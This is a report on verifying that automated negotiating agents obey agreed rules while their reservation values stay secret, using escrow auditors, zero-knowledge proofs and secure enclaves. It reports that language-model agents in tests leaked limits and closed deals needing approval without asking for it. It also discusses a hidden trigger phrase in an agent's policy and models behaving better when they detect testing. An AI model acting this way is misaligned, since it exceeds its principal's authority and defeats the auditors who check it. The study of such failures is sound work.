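# Verifying a negotiating agent's policy without revealing its reservation value: auditors, zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves

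## What is to be proved, and what must stay secret

An automated negotiating agent is a program that bargains over prices and terms for a person or firm, called its principal. Such agents already close real deals. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let about seventy people use its Claude models to buy and sell for them for a week, and the agents struck 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). Walmart uses automated systems to conclude binding contracts, according to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026).

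A negotiating agent needs its principal's reservation value, the worst price the principal would accept (a maximum for a buyer, a minimum for a seller). The counterparty, meaning the opposing party and its agent, would profit from learning that number. The counterparty may also have good reason to ask for evidence that the agent follows agreed rules, but the obvious evidence, the agent's instructions and code, contains the number.

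A buyer's agent and a seller's agent are negotiating the price of one good, in whole numbers from 0 to 100. The buyer's agent may pay up to 80, the seller's agent may accept as little as 60, and neither has seen the other's limit. Any price between 60 and 80 suits both principals, so there are 20 points of gain to divide, and a price of 70 divides them evenly.

### Why the limit stays secret

Suppose the buyer's agent reveals the buyer's reservation value of 80. The seller's agent can then hold out for 79 or 80. The buyer would still take that over no deal, but would lose almost all of its share of the gains from the trade.

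Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent loses by revealing its limit, using a benchmark of 1,764 scenarios such as refunds, bills and private sales. The counterparty follows a script: once the agent states its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and does not move again. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could reach, a careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else in the strategy, the average fell to 0.00. The script guarantees that result, and Liu describes it as harsher than present language-model counterparties, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. With two language models as the agent, the same added sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 against the same script, counting only cases where both versions reached a deal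 and the agent had not already revealed its limit.

The 17 open-weight models in Liu's test stated their principal's limit at rates ranging from 2% to 80% of episodes. One of them, negotiating an internet bill, asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the parties agreed "at or above $145", and it got $145.

The evidence is more mixed when language models negotiate on both sides. Erdogan and colleagues scored an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0, so a price of 79 in the example above would score 0.19. When they told both agents both limits, instead of only whether a deal was possible, the average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7 but rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. An exposed limit is therefore not always exploited, but a principal can rarely choose which model the other side uses.

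Lawyers' professional ethics allow this secrecy. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the template for most US states' rules on lawyers' conduct, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under Comment 2 to the rule, by convention, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. ABA Journal's *Rules Of The Game* reports that the association's ethics committee applied this comment in Formal Opinion 06-439 to lawyers who present a bargaining position without disclosing the client's "bottom line". A lawyer also generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, according to a comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*.

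How far the licence goes is disputed. The law professor Lisa Dolak, in *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, reads Comment 2 as ordinarily allowing a lawyer to misstate the client's number. One justification she lists is that a ban would put scrupulous lawyers at a disadvantage, since such misstatements are very hard to detect. She also prints a reply from a critic who holds that a lawyer may decline to give the number but may not lie about it. The dispute hardly matters here, because both sides permit silence, and the buyer's agent can keep the 80 secret without misstating it. These rules bind lawyers rather than programs, but agency law also supports silence. Liu draws on the American Law Institute's restatement of that law, under which an agent owes its principal confidentiality.

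Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) offer a workable standard for secrecy in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*: the other side should learn no more than it would if a perfectly trustworthy mediator held the secret and announced only the agreed results. Suppose the seller's reservation value is 60 and the buyer offers 55. The mediator would announce that the offer is too low, so the buyer would learn that the seller's limit is above 55, and no method can hide that. A series of offers can reveal much more, even under full cryptographic protection, according to Rani's *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026).

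### Four constraints worth verifying

A constraint is a rule the agent is supposed to obey, and the verifier is the party that wants to check whether it does. The verifier is either the counterparty or someone the counterparty relies on. Four constraints cover most of what a counterparty could reasonably ask for.

1. Every offer lies within the agent's authority. For the buyer's agent this means no offer above 80. The seller cares because the buyer might disown a deal struck at 85. The worry has some basis: in Liu's tests the language models either closed a deal that needed the principal's approval without asking for it, or handed over a protected document unasked, in 2% to 23% of episodes. The protocol in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) addresses this constraint by attaching to each offer a proof that the price lies inside a hidden range.

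2. The agent follows a fixed acceptance rule. The buyer's agent might, for instance, accept the first price at or below 76. The seller need not know the 76. What it wants to know is that the threshold stood before the talks began and does not slide down each time the seller concedes a point.

3. Offers do not depend on the counterparty's personal data. If the seller's agent asks 74, the buyer would like to know that its browsing history did not produce the figure. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which they estimate that personalized prices raise a firm's profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut total consumer surplus by 23%. More than 60% of the customers paid less under personalization, so not every buyer would want this constraint.

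4. The agent makes no false factual statements. "Another buyer has offered 78" is a statement of fact, and Dolak notes that a lawyer who invents or inflates a rival offer breaks Rule 4.1 and may be liable for fraud. "We would not go below 70" belongs, by the convention in Comment 2, to the ordinary bluster of bargaining. A verifier therefore has to tell the two kinds of sentence apart in free text. That is hard to do by formula: Liu's benchmark checks its other duties mechanically from the logs, but for false claims to the counterparty it has only a protocol for a language-model judge, and Liu kept that judge out of the published figures.

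Some of the four are much easier to write down than others. Authority is a single comparison between two numbers, but truthfulness requires a record of what is true, which somebody has to supply.

### Three claims that "the agent complies" can stand for

An agent's policy is the full rule by which it turns what it knows and hears into offers, statements and acceptances. For an agent built on a language model, that includes the model's weights, the prompt, the tools, the memory and the surrounding code. Write π for the policy, x for everything that goes into it at a given moment (the private limit, the messages so far, any data about the counterparty) and a for the move that comes out. A certificate of compliance might then support any of these claims:

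- This move obeys the rule: x and a together satisfy the constraint.
- This move came from the committed policy: a = π(x), where π is the policy that the principal fixed in advance. If the policy draws its moves at random, as language models usually do, a must be an honest draw.
- The policy would obey the rule on every input: for each possible x, the move π(x) satisfies the constraint.

People easily confuse these claims, and the example shows why they should not. Suppose the buyer fixes this policy in advance. The agent opens at 50, raises its offer by 5 each round and accepts any price up to 76. But if the seller's message contains the words "final offer", the agent offers 95.

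In the actual negotiation, the seller's agent never writes those two common words. The buyer's agent offers 50, 55, 60 and 65, and the seller's agent accepts 65. The buyer could prove that all four offers were below 80 and came from the committed policy, but the policy would still let the agent exceed its authority if someone typed those words.

An offer could also respect the limit without coming from the policy, for example if the buyer overrode the agent and typed in 65 by hand. If the seller had written "final offer", the 95 would have come from the policy but broken the rule. Even a policy that obeys the rule on every input gives the seller no assurance about the offer on the table unless the seller also knows that this policy produced it. If both are true, the offer must comply.

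Constraint 3 is hard to check under this scheme, because a single move isn't enough to judge whether the agent complied. The seller's 74 depends on the buyer's postcode if the seller's agent would have asked a buyer who lived elsewhere for a different amount. Evidence that the postcode never reached the agent would settle the question for that move, so Xie treats evidence about which data went in as separate from evidence that the committed code ran.

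Checking every input one by one is infeasible even for a simple policy. One that reads only ten successive prices from the seller has 101¹⁰ possible input sequences, about 10²⁰. The verifier can sometimes use the policy's structure instead. If the last line of the program caps every offer at 80, the agent stays within its authority on all inputs, whatever the rest of the code does. Canetti and colleagues analyze a subtler case, in which a seller offers a half chance of winning the good at one hidden price and the remaining half at a second hidden price. They show that buyers of every valuation do best to report it honestly if and only if the first price is no higher than the second, so checking one inequality settles the question for all buyers. There is no obvious inequality of this kind for checking the truthfulness of everything a language model might write in reply to free text.

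Published systems differ in which claim they support. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) supports the first, since each proof certifies a single action and the agent never has to produce a certified program for the whole task. The scheme of Canetti and colleagues supports the other two in separate messages. The message at the start proves that the hidden rules have a stated property, and the one after the bids proves that the announced outcome came from those rules.

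A true certificate can also fail to settle the dispute. In Xie's analysis, verification lowers suspicion only about the proposition it covers. Suppose both sides promise that the buyer will keep a fifth of the good's value. The seller's agent estimates that value at 90 and asks 72. The buyer's agent estimates it at 85 and refuses to pay more than 68. Each can prove that it followed its rule, but they still don't trade because they disagree about the value.

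### The instruments, and what they leave to trust

A commitment is a cryptographic message that fixes a value without revealing it. If the buyer sends the seller a commitment to the number 80 before the first offer, the seller cannot read the number from it, and the buyer cannot later claim it was 75. The same technique works for a whole policy.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Once the seller holds the commitment to 80, the buyer's agent can offer 65 and prove that 65 does not exceed the committed number. The seller learns only that the committed number is at least 65.

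A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area where code runs out of reach of the machine's owner. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a negotiation in which both parties' agents run inside an enclave and can speak openly to each other. The enclave releases the result if they agree and deletes the session if they do not.

Remote attestation is a report, signed with a hardware key, that identifies the code running in an enclave. It lets the seller confirm that the buyer's machine is running the agreed program. Someone still has to examine the program to determine whether it obeys the constraints on every input.

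Each of these guarantees depends on trust assumptions, conditions that must hold but that the verifier cannot check. Cryptographic methods like those of Canetti and colleagues require that no realistic adversary can perform certain computations. Enclaves require the hardware to keep data secret, which Stephenson and colleagues concede it does not do perfectly in practice. Other assumptions concern neither cryptography nor hardware, such as the "committed-value assumption" named in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026). For example, if the buyer has authorized 80 but the agent's operator commits to 100, every later proof that an offer is below the committed number will be valid, even for an offer of 95.

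There are three competing proposals for how the buyer's agent should show the seller that it follows the rules. In the first, the parties confidentially give the agent or its secrets to an escrow auditor, a neutral party that inspects them and reports only the findings agreed on beforehand. In the second, the agent's side makes cryptographic commitments to its limit and policy and proves compliance in zero knowledge, so no outsider sees either. In the third, the agent runs in a secure enclave, and the seller relies on the hardware's signed attestation of what code is running there.

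## The case for a neutral auditor with sealed access

An escrow auditor needs no cryptography or special hardware, and people bargained through neutral parties long before software could negotiate for them. In the older arrangements, the neutral party holds one number from each side and never has to judge anyone's conduct.

### Neutral parties that compare two numbers

*Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, working paper 1994, journal article 1995) proposed such an arrangement for lawsuits. The plaintiff and the defendant each send a secret cash figure to an escrow agent, who could be the clerk of the court. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, the agent announces only that there is no settlement, so neither side learns the other's figure or even whether the other side sent one.

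The buyer with a limit of 80 and the seller with a limit of 60 could use the same device. If both sent their true limits, they would trade at 70. The neutral party keeps the figures secret but cannot make either side send its true limit, and both are tempted to misstate it because the figures also move the price. If the buyer sends 70 instead of 80 and the seller sends 60, the buyer pays only 65. But if the seller sends 72, the buyer's figure is below the seller's and the two lose a deal worth 20 points.

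The outcome also reveals information. A buyer who sent 80 and pays 70 can work out that the seller sent 60. Gertner and Miller see little harm in this because a settled case leaves nothing to exploit, though the buyer might use the information if the two negotiate again. If there is no deal, a buyer who sent 80 learns that the seller did not send a figure of 80 or less, while a buyer who sent 5 learns almost nothing. So neither side can probe the other's limit without making an offer that it would have to honor.

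That protection is meant to speed up settlements. A plaintiff who openly asks for a modest sum suggests that the case is weak, and the defendant can respond with a low counteroffer, so both sides hold back. In Gertner and Miller's model, the plaintiff knows the true damages and the defendant knows only their range. Suppose the damages are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, waiting costs each side 5, and a trial costs each side another 10. Without an escrow, their formulas imply that no case settles early. The defendant later offers 10, plaintiffs with damages up to 20 accept, and the rest go to trial, so each side expects to spend 13. With an escrow, up to a fifth of all cases settle before any costs arise, and each side's expected spending can fall to 10. But it may stay at 13, because the model also has an equilibrium in which neither side uses the escrow. A later bargaining experiment,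 *Settlement escrows* (2004), found significantly higher settlement rates with the escrow when the parties had unequal information.

Gertner and Miller recommend a single attempt, unless the parties learn something new in between, because parties who know they can try again will open with an aggressive figure and save the reasonable one for later. The device also suits disputes about money alone, so it fits a property sale, where often little except the price is unsettled, much better than a labor contract with dozens of clauses. Because the side that proposes an escrow may look weak, Gertner and Miller wanted courts to provide one by default. A marketplace for negotiating agents could similarly audit everybody, so that requesting an audit wouldn't make a party look weak.

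Cybersettle, a New York company, put blind bidding online for insurance claims. The insurer enters three offers, one for each round, and the claimant's lawyer enters three demands, as Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes. The system compares each pair in turn and settles at the midpoint if the offer exceeds the demand. In the $12.5 million dispute, the first submission failed, and the parties resubmitted twice the next day before settling on the third attempt. Cybersettle thus allowed many more tries than Gertner and Miller would have liked. Lawyers were wary at first, but by 2004 they were taking part in almost half of the online attempts that the other side started, according to Claims Journal (2004). PropertyCasualty360's *Cybersettle launches new settlement system* (2007) reported a total of over 160,000 transactions and more than $1 billion in settlements.

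Cybersettle never has to decide whether anyone lied, because the parties exchange only numbers. A neutral party that vouches for the sentences a language-model agent writes needs to see much more than Cybersettle does.

### Depositing a whole agent

Before anything changes hands, the two sides agree on the constraints, on the tests and on the exact statements that the auditor may report. An audit of the buyer's agent would then go like this:

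1. The buyer deposits its limit of 80 and the whole agent: the model's weights, the prompt, the tools, the memory and the surrounding code. If the model belongs to a company that does not hand out its weights, the auditor has to use the company's interface and take its word that the model stays the same. The auditor also records a digital fingerprint of every file it receives, so that nobody can argue later about what the deposit contained.

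2. The auditor runs the sealed copy against simulated sellers. It can change the limit, provoke the agent, or repeat a whole negotiation with one detail altered.

3. The auditor issues a certificate with the agreed findings and nothing else, such as "In 3,000 test negotiations, the agent never offered more than its limit." The wording matters, since "never offered more than 80" would give the secret away. So would letting the seller add questions as it goes along. Seven yes-or-no answers ("Is the limit above 50?") are enough to single out one whole number between 0 and 100.

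4. After the deal, the auditor reads the logs of the real negotiation. It checks each offer against the limit and each factual claim against what the agent knew. The seller has its own copy of the messages, so the buyer cannot quietly drop one. Whether the agent in the logs is the one that the auditor tested is a separate problem.

5. The auditor destroys the deposit or returns it. Nobody can prove that no copy survives, and the auditor's staff may remember the number. The parties also have to decide how long the auditor keeps the logs, because a dispute may come up months after the deal.

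The sealed copy makes one of the four constraints much easier to check. An auditor who holds the seller's agent can test whether the buyer's postcode influenced an asking price of 74 by rerunning the same conversation with another postcode and seeing whether the price changes. If the agent draws its moves at random, the auditor must run each version many times and compare the average prices. If asking prices typically vary by about 5 points around their average, the auditor needs about 400 runs per postcode for a four-in-five chance of detecting an average difference of one point, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

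The fixed acceptance rule is even easier to check. The auditor records the threshold of 76 and the deposit date, and afterwards confirms that the agent applied that threshold throughout.

This kind of audit remains largely a proposal. Outside evaluators test AI models, often through an interface and without access to the weights, but they have mostly looked for dangerous capabilities. No published audit appears to have certified a bargaining policy. Liu's benchmark comes closest to a ready-made test plan, but Liu used it for research, not to audit an agent as a neutral party holding one side's secrets.

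### Rules that need judgment

An auditor is most useful for checking whether an agent is honest. Suppose the seller's agent writes, "Another buyer has offered 78." The auditor can ask the seller for the message containing that offer, check its date and, if necessary, call the rival buyer. The auditor can then tell the first buyer whether the statement was true without revealing who the rival is.

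Suppose the agent writes, "We have serious interest from other buyers," when only one person has asked for a brochure. Whether that statement is false depends on what a buyer would take it to mean, what the agent said before, and perhaps what is normal in that line of business. People who judge disputes for a living regularly handle such questions by reading the context and asking follow-up questions. A cryptographic proof needs a precise statement, and nobody has written down a formula that separates a misleading hint from ordinary sales talk.

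The parties can also write a duty to bargain in good faith, or not to put undue pressure on a customer, in plain words and leave its application to the auditor. A human auditor may notice misconduct that nobody thought to list. But if the certificate is limited to agreed findings, the auditor cannot report it, so the parties should include a finding such as "other serious misconduct: yes or no".

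Two competent auditors may judge the brochure differently, and the counterparty cannot check either verdict because the evidence is secret. A language model could act as the judge, perhaps inside an enclave, and both sides could test it beforehand on invented cases. Its verdicts would be more repeatable, but not necessarily right.

### What a clean test certifies

Testing can at least put a number on the remaining risk. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of negotiations, and the auditor runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no violation at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the violation rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

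(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore about 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean runs. A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, so it need not invalidate a certificate that states a rate.

A test of 150 runs is good enough to catch the faults that agents have today. The language models in Liu's tests broke the rules on approval and protected documents at least 2% of the time. At a 2% rate, 150 runs have a 95% chance of turning up at least one violation.

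The formula assumes that the runs are independent. An auditor who runs each of 100 scenarios 30 times also has 3,000 runs, but has tested only 100 situations. If the agent passes in all of them, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the agent reliably misbehaves in less than about 3% of such situations. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation. If the judge misses half of the lies, the upper bound on the rate of lying doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

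A worse problem is that the bound covers only situations like those in the tests. The buyer's agent in the earlier example offers 95 whenever it reads "final offer", and an auditor's tests would probably include such common words. But if the trigger were an odd phrase that turns up in one test negotiation in 100,000, 3,000 runs would have a 97% chance of missing it. A certificate that the violation rate is below 0.1% would be correct, yet a seller who knew the phrase could get an offer of 95 every time. A counterparty can keep searching for such a phrase from deal to deal, while the auditor only samples situations. Language models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in a real negotiation.

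Sealed access helps here because the auditor can inspect the agent as well as run it. If the trigger is a line in the prompt or the code, the auditor can read it. If the surrounding code caps every offer at the limit, the auditor can confirm that the cap works without statistical testing. The auditor can't read a trigger in a model's weights directly, but can use the weights to search systematically for phrases that make a bad offer more likely. If that search finds nothing, the certificate becomes more credible, though nobody can state the increase as a percentage.

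### Neutral parties that leaked or did not check

In January 1797, Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered the publisher Vieweg an epic poem, *Hermann and Dorothea*. He gave an intermediary, Counsel Böttiger, a sealed note with his minimum price and asked Vieweg to make an offer. If the offer was lower than the price in the note, Goethe would take the note back unopened and end the talks. If it was higher, Vieweg would pay only the price in the note.

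Under these rules a higher offer could not raise the price, so Vieweg had every reason to name the most he was willing to pay. Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, argue that Goethe chose the rules to find out what his work was worth to a publisher. They also explain that he needed Böttiger because, if he had kept the secret price to himself, he could have changed it after seeing the offer.

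Böttiger then wrote to Vieweg, as a friend, that he could not bid less than 200 Friedrichs d'or. That was worth 1,000 talers, the exact price in the note, and Vieweg offered it. The leak cost Goethe no money, according to Moldovanu and Tietzel, but he never learned how high Vieweg would have gone. They estimate that Vieweg made 2,600 talers on the first edition. In an ordinary negotiation, where no sealed note fixes the price, the same hint could have been expensive. Goethe also could not have noticed the leak, since he saw only an offer that met his demand.

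Dark pools are a modern equivalent on a much larger scale. They are private venues for trading shares, usually run by brokers, that hide orders from the wider market. An order often includes the worst price the customer will accept, so the operator holds many reservation values.

ITG, a broker that ran a dark pool called POSIT, is the closest parallel to an escrow agent who exploits a secret. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) found that ITG ran a secret trading desk for its own profit while telling the public that it traded only for customers. For eight months the desk had live feeds of customers' orders and trades, and one of its strategies was to trade against those customers in POSIT. In all, the desk traded about 262 million shares with subscribers who did not know who they were trading with. ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million.

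Information can also leak without a secret trading desk. From at least April 2008 until August 2013, Credit Suisse sent confidential order data from its Crossfinder pool to another of its systems, which decided where to route customers' orders. Until July 2011 it also sent data to a program that advertised waiting orders to two stock exchanges. By default, that program left out orders from investors such as pension funds, because the bank assumed that they cared about confidentiality. It included orders from banks and brokers, and Credit Suisse generally did not tell them that they could opt out. These findings come from an SEC order (2016), which Credit Suisse accepted without admitting or denying them. An SEC rule already required the bank to protect this information.

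Barclays failed in a different way. It had promised to police its dark pool continuously for predatory trading and to run weekly surveillance reports, but it did neither as promised, according to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016). Barclays also moved some subscribers from the most aggressive categories into the least aggressive ones, so customers who had chosen to block aggressive traders went on trading with them. An auditor who skipped the tests, or altered a result to please a client, would similarly mislead a counterparty that relied on its certificate. Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $70 million. The SEC also faulted its safeguards for confidential trading information, according to a case summary by FINRA (2021), the brokerage industry's own regulator.

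We can't tell from these cases how often intermediaries fail, because nobody investigates the ones that keep their secrets. The brokers also had other businesses that could profit from the information, which a firm that only audits would not. But they were regulated and had a legal duty of confidentiality, and Credit Suisse's practice still lasted about five years.

### What would keep an auditor honest

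The usual safeguard against a dishonest intermediary is liability. The auditor signs a contract that makes a leak cost more than it earns, but how well this deters leaks depends on the chance of detection. ITG's secret desk took in about $2.1 million, and the settlement cost the company $20.3 million. If money were the only consideration, a penalty of that size would make such a scheme unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught were above about 10%. ITG paid another $12 million in a second SEC case, over disclosures of customers' confidential trading information between 2010 and 2015, according to the SEC (2018). Most of that conduct came before the first settlement, so the second case is weak evidence of whether the first penalty worked.

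A leak in a negotiation between two parties is probably harder to catch. A seller who holds out for 79 may have received a hint from the auditor, or may just be stubborn. A principal could make a leak easier to detect by occasionally depositing an agent with an invented limit and checking whether the counterparty's demands move toward it. Even then, the principal would need a long series of deals to make a case against the auditor.

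Changing auditors regularly guards against favoritism, because no auditor has time to become as friendly with one side as Böttiger was with Vieweg. But each change also exposes the agent to another firm. That hardly matters for a reservation value that expires with the deal, though it matters more for a prompt or bargaining strategy that the principal wants to use for years.

Splitting the deposit protects secrecy more directly. To split the limit of 80, the buyer picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and gives it to one auditor. A second auditor gets 43, the number added to 37 to reach 80. (If the random number is larger than the limit, the count wraps around from 100 to 0.) Neither auditor can learn anything about the limit from its own number, so both would have to cooperate to leak it.

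This doesn't work for the agent itself, because nobody can run a program from half of its files. The buyer can instead divide the work between two auditors. One tests the agent with invented limits and never learns the real limit of 80. The other knows the limit, never sees the agent, and checks the finished offers against it. The buyer has to keep its real figures out of the prompt and load them separately, because an instruction such as "accept anything up to 76" in the test copy would reveal most of what the first auditor isn't supposed to know.

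Paying the auditor also creates a conflict of interest. If the buyer pays for the audit of its own agent, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the buyer can hire a different auditor next time. If the seller pays, the auditor has a reason to be harsh or to hint at the buyer's limit. Splitting the cost equally does not help much if one side is a retailer that needs thousands of audits a year and the other is someone buying a sofa, because the auditor's future income depends on the retailer, whoever pays for this audit.

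A marketplace could charge all its users a fixed fee, pick an auditor at random for each deal and pay that auditor the same amount whatever the finding. Neither the buyer nor the seller could then reward a lenient auditor with more work. But the marketplace would become the auditor's customer, and if it earns a commission on every completed sale, it has a reason to prefer auditors who rarely object.

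## The case for zero-knowledge proofs of prices and bargaining rules

Zero-knowledge proofs let the seller check the buyer's compliance on its own computer, for any rule that the parties can write down exactly. Nobody then has to choose an auditor, pay one or make sure it is honest.

The most general result comes from Canetti and colleagues and concerns mechanisms. In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome. A simple example is "Sell for 60 to a buyer who values the good at 60 or more." Canetti and colleagues show that a party can commit to any mechanism, prove that it has certain properties and then run it, all without disclosing it. Their method doesn't need a mediator, who could leak the price.

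### What the theorem guarantees

In the protocol, the seller first sends a commitment to its rule, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has the promised properties. The buyer then reports how much it values the good. Finally, the seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed rule produces it for that report. The buyer's software checks both proofs.

Canetti and colleagues focus on two properties: nobody loses by taking part, and honest reporting is everyone's best strategy. The protocol also works for other properties if someone can state them formally and supply a proof of reasonable length.

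The theorem's four requirements depend on two numbers the parties can choose: B, the computing power of the strongest cheat they want to guard against, and ε, the small chance of failure they will tolerate.

- Implementing: if the seller follows the protocol, every check passes and the outcome is the one that its rule prescribes.
- Committing: suppose a seller with computing power up to B tries to cheat. There must be a rule with the promised properties, fixed before the buyer's report, such that the chance of passing every check with a different outcome is at most ε.
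- Hiding: suppose two rules have the promised properties and give the same outcome for the buyer's report. A buyer with computing power up to B sees all the messages and guesses which rule the seller used. The chance that it names the first rule may differ by at most ε between the two cases.
- Computationally unobtrusive: the honest parties' work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the rule, the length of its proof and the rule's running time. It grows more slowly than any power of B or 1/ε, so protection against a much stronger cheat costs little extra.

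No protocol can meet perfect versions of these requirements all at once, which is why B and ε are there. The theorem also assumes that certain computations are infeasible. Any one of four standard assumptions is enough:

- RSA: nobody can take roots modulo a large number without knowing its prime factors.
- Learning with errors: nobody can solve a large system of linear equations whose results contain small random errors.
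- Decisional Diffie–Hellman together with learning parity with noise: the former concerns recognizing related powers of a number, and the latter is a binary version of learning with errors.
- Bilinear Diffie–Hellman: a variant for a special kind of elliptic curve.

Anyone who broke the protocol could use the same method to solve the underlying problem, and so attack many systems people already rely on.

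The two sides still have to trust their software. Canetti and colleagues compare this to trusting a web browser, which a reputable company writes and independent experts examine. Unlike an escrow auditor, the software company never receives the seller's secret rule, because the rule is readable only on the seller's computer.

### A secret floor of 6, step by step

Canetti and colleagues' simplest example has one buyer and one seller with a secret floor. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7, so three binary digits (bits) can represent any price. The seller's floor is 6, which is 110 in binary, and the good is worth 4 to the buyer. Under the seller's rule, a buyer whose value is at least 6 pays 6, and anyone else gets nothing. The seller therefore has to show that the floor is above 4 without revealing that it is 6.

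All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so 3⁴ = 81 counts as 12. Real systems use far larger numbers, but the steps are the same. Both sides know two base numbers, g = 2 and h = 3. For each bit of the floor, the seller picks a random secret exponent from 1 to 10, then raises g to that power if the bit is 0, or h if the bit is 1.

| Bit of the floor | Secret exponent | Commitment that the buyer sees |
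|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | h⁴ = 3⁴ = 12 |
| 1 | 6 | h⁶ = 3⁶ = 16 |
| 0 | 7 | g⁷ = 2⁷ = 13 |

The buyer sees only 12, 16 and 13. It can't tell that 12 stands for a 1, because 12 is also 2¹⁰. Every possible commitment is both a power of 2 and a power of 3, and the random exponent makes them all equally likely whether the bit is 0 or 1.

The seller can't later change the 1 to a 0 without finding the exponent 10, and finding such an exponent is the discrete logarithm problem. With numbers this small anyone can try all ten exponents, but with large ones no known method finishes in a useful time on an ordinary computer. A seller who knew both exponents could work out that 3 = 2⁸, so changing a bit is at least as hard as finding the link between the two bases. The bases have to come from public randomness, because a seller who constructed h from g would know that link from the start.

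The buyer now reports 4, and the seller has to prove that the floor is at least 5, or 101 in binary. The general test looks at each 1 in the target number. The floor must have a 1 in the same place, or a 1 in some earlier place where the target has a 0. For 101, this gives two statements:

1. The first bit of the floor is 1.
2. The second or the third bit of the floor is 1, or both are.

Only 101, 110 and 111 (5, 6 and 7) pass. For the commitments, this means the seller has to prove that it knows the power of 3 that gives 12, and either the power that gives 16 or the power that gives 13.

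The first statement needs only a standard proof that the seller knows one exponent. For the second, the seller uses a technique that Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers published in 1994. It knows the exponent for 16, which is 6, but knows no power of 3 that gives 13, because it made that commitment from g. The proof goes like this:

1. For 16, the seller draws a random number, 2, and computes 3² = 9. For 13, it makes up the rest of the exchange in advance: a challenge of 3 and an answer of 1. It then works backward to the opening number that makes them fit, which is 6. It sends 9 and 6.
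2. The buyer replies with a random challenge from 1 to 11, say 8.
3. The seller splits the 8 into two challenges. It has already used 3 for the commitment 13, so 5 is left for the commitment 16. Its answer there is 2 + 5 × 6 = 32, which counts as 10 because exponents use remainders after division by 11. It sends the challenges 5 and 3 and the answers 10 and 1.
4. The buyer checks that 5 + 3 = 8, and that both answers fit: 3¹⁰ = 9 × 16⁵ and 3¹ = 6 × 13³. Both sides of the first equation come to 8, and both sides of the second come to 3.

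The seller could fake the part about 13 because it chose that challenge itself. It couldn't fake both parts, because the two challenges must add up to a number that the buyer picks afterwards. A seller who knew neither exponent would have to guess the buyer's number in advance, which would succeed one time in 11 here and practically never with large numbers.

The buyer can't tell which part is fake, because both parts pass the same test and look equally random. If the floor had been 5, the seller would have faked the part about the second bit instead, and the messages would have looked no different. So the buyer learns only that the floor is above 4, meaning it is 5, 6 or 7.

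### What the two sides still disclose

The buyer in this example tells the seller its value of 4. This doesn't hurt the buyer in the current sale, because the seller has already fixed its floor and can't raise it. But if the two negotiate again, the seller will know what the buyer was willing to pay. Canetti and colleagues designed the protocol to protect the party that sets the rule, and they suggest that companies may care more about such secrecy than their customers do.

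A trade also reveals the seller's floor. A buyer who reported 7 would pay 6, and the seller would reveal the three exponents to prove that 6 was the committed price. Canetti and colleagues have a version that avoids this. The buyer pays 8 with probability 6/8 and otherwise pays nothing, so the average payment is 6 but the buyer sees only an 8 or a 0. The two sides generate the random draw together so that neither can rig it. This might suit a company that makes thousands of small purchases, but it is unlikely to suit someone buying a house.

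An acceptance rule for haggling needs less disclosure than either version. Suppose the buyer's agent commits to accepting any price up to 76, and the seller asks for 90, 84, 78 and finally 74. After each of the first three requests, the agent proves that the price is above its committed threshold. At 74 it proves that the price is not above the threshold, and accepts. It never has to open the commitment, because the seller's request sets the price. The seller learns only that the threshold is between 74 and 77, and that it was the same number throughout. An earlier version of the work by Canetti and colleagues also covered hidden strategies in games with several moves, which resemble a real negotiation more closely than a single report does.

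Proofs like these take little computation, and Canetti and colleagues say that their examples could run on a smartwatch. The buyer doesn't have to send the challenge, because the seller can compute it by applying a hash function, whose output it can't predict, to its own earlier messages. The same technique can prove the result of any other computation, though the work grows with the number of steps. To prove a sum, for example, the seller also commits to the carried digits and proves each step of the addition.

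Quantum computers would break the discrete logarithm problem, so Canetti and colleagues say the protocols in their examples would need replacing. A seller with a quantum computer could change its floor after hearing the buyer's value, but a buyer with one still couldn't read the floor from old messages, because each commitment is consistent with both a 0 and a 1.

### A proof with every offer

An agent that makes its own offers can attach a proof to each one. It helps to commit to the entire number at once instead of bit by bit. Damle, Faltings and Gujar (2019) describe the usual method, the Pedersen commitment, in *A Practical Solution to Yao's Millionaires' Problem*. To commit to a limit of 80, the buyer picks a random number r and sends g⁸⁰ × hʳ.

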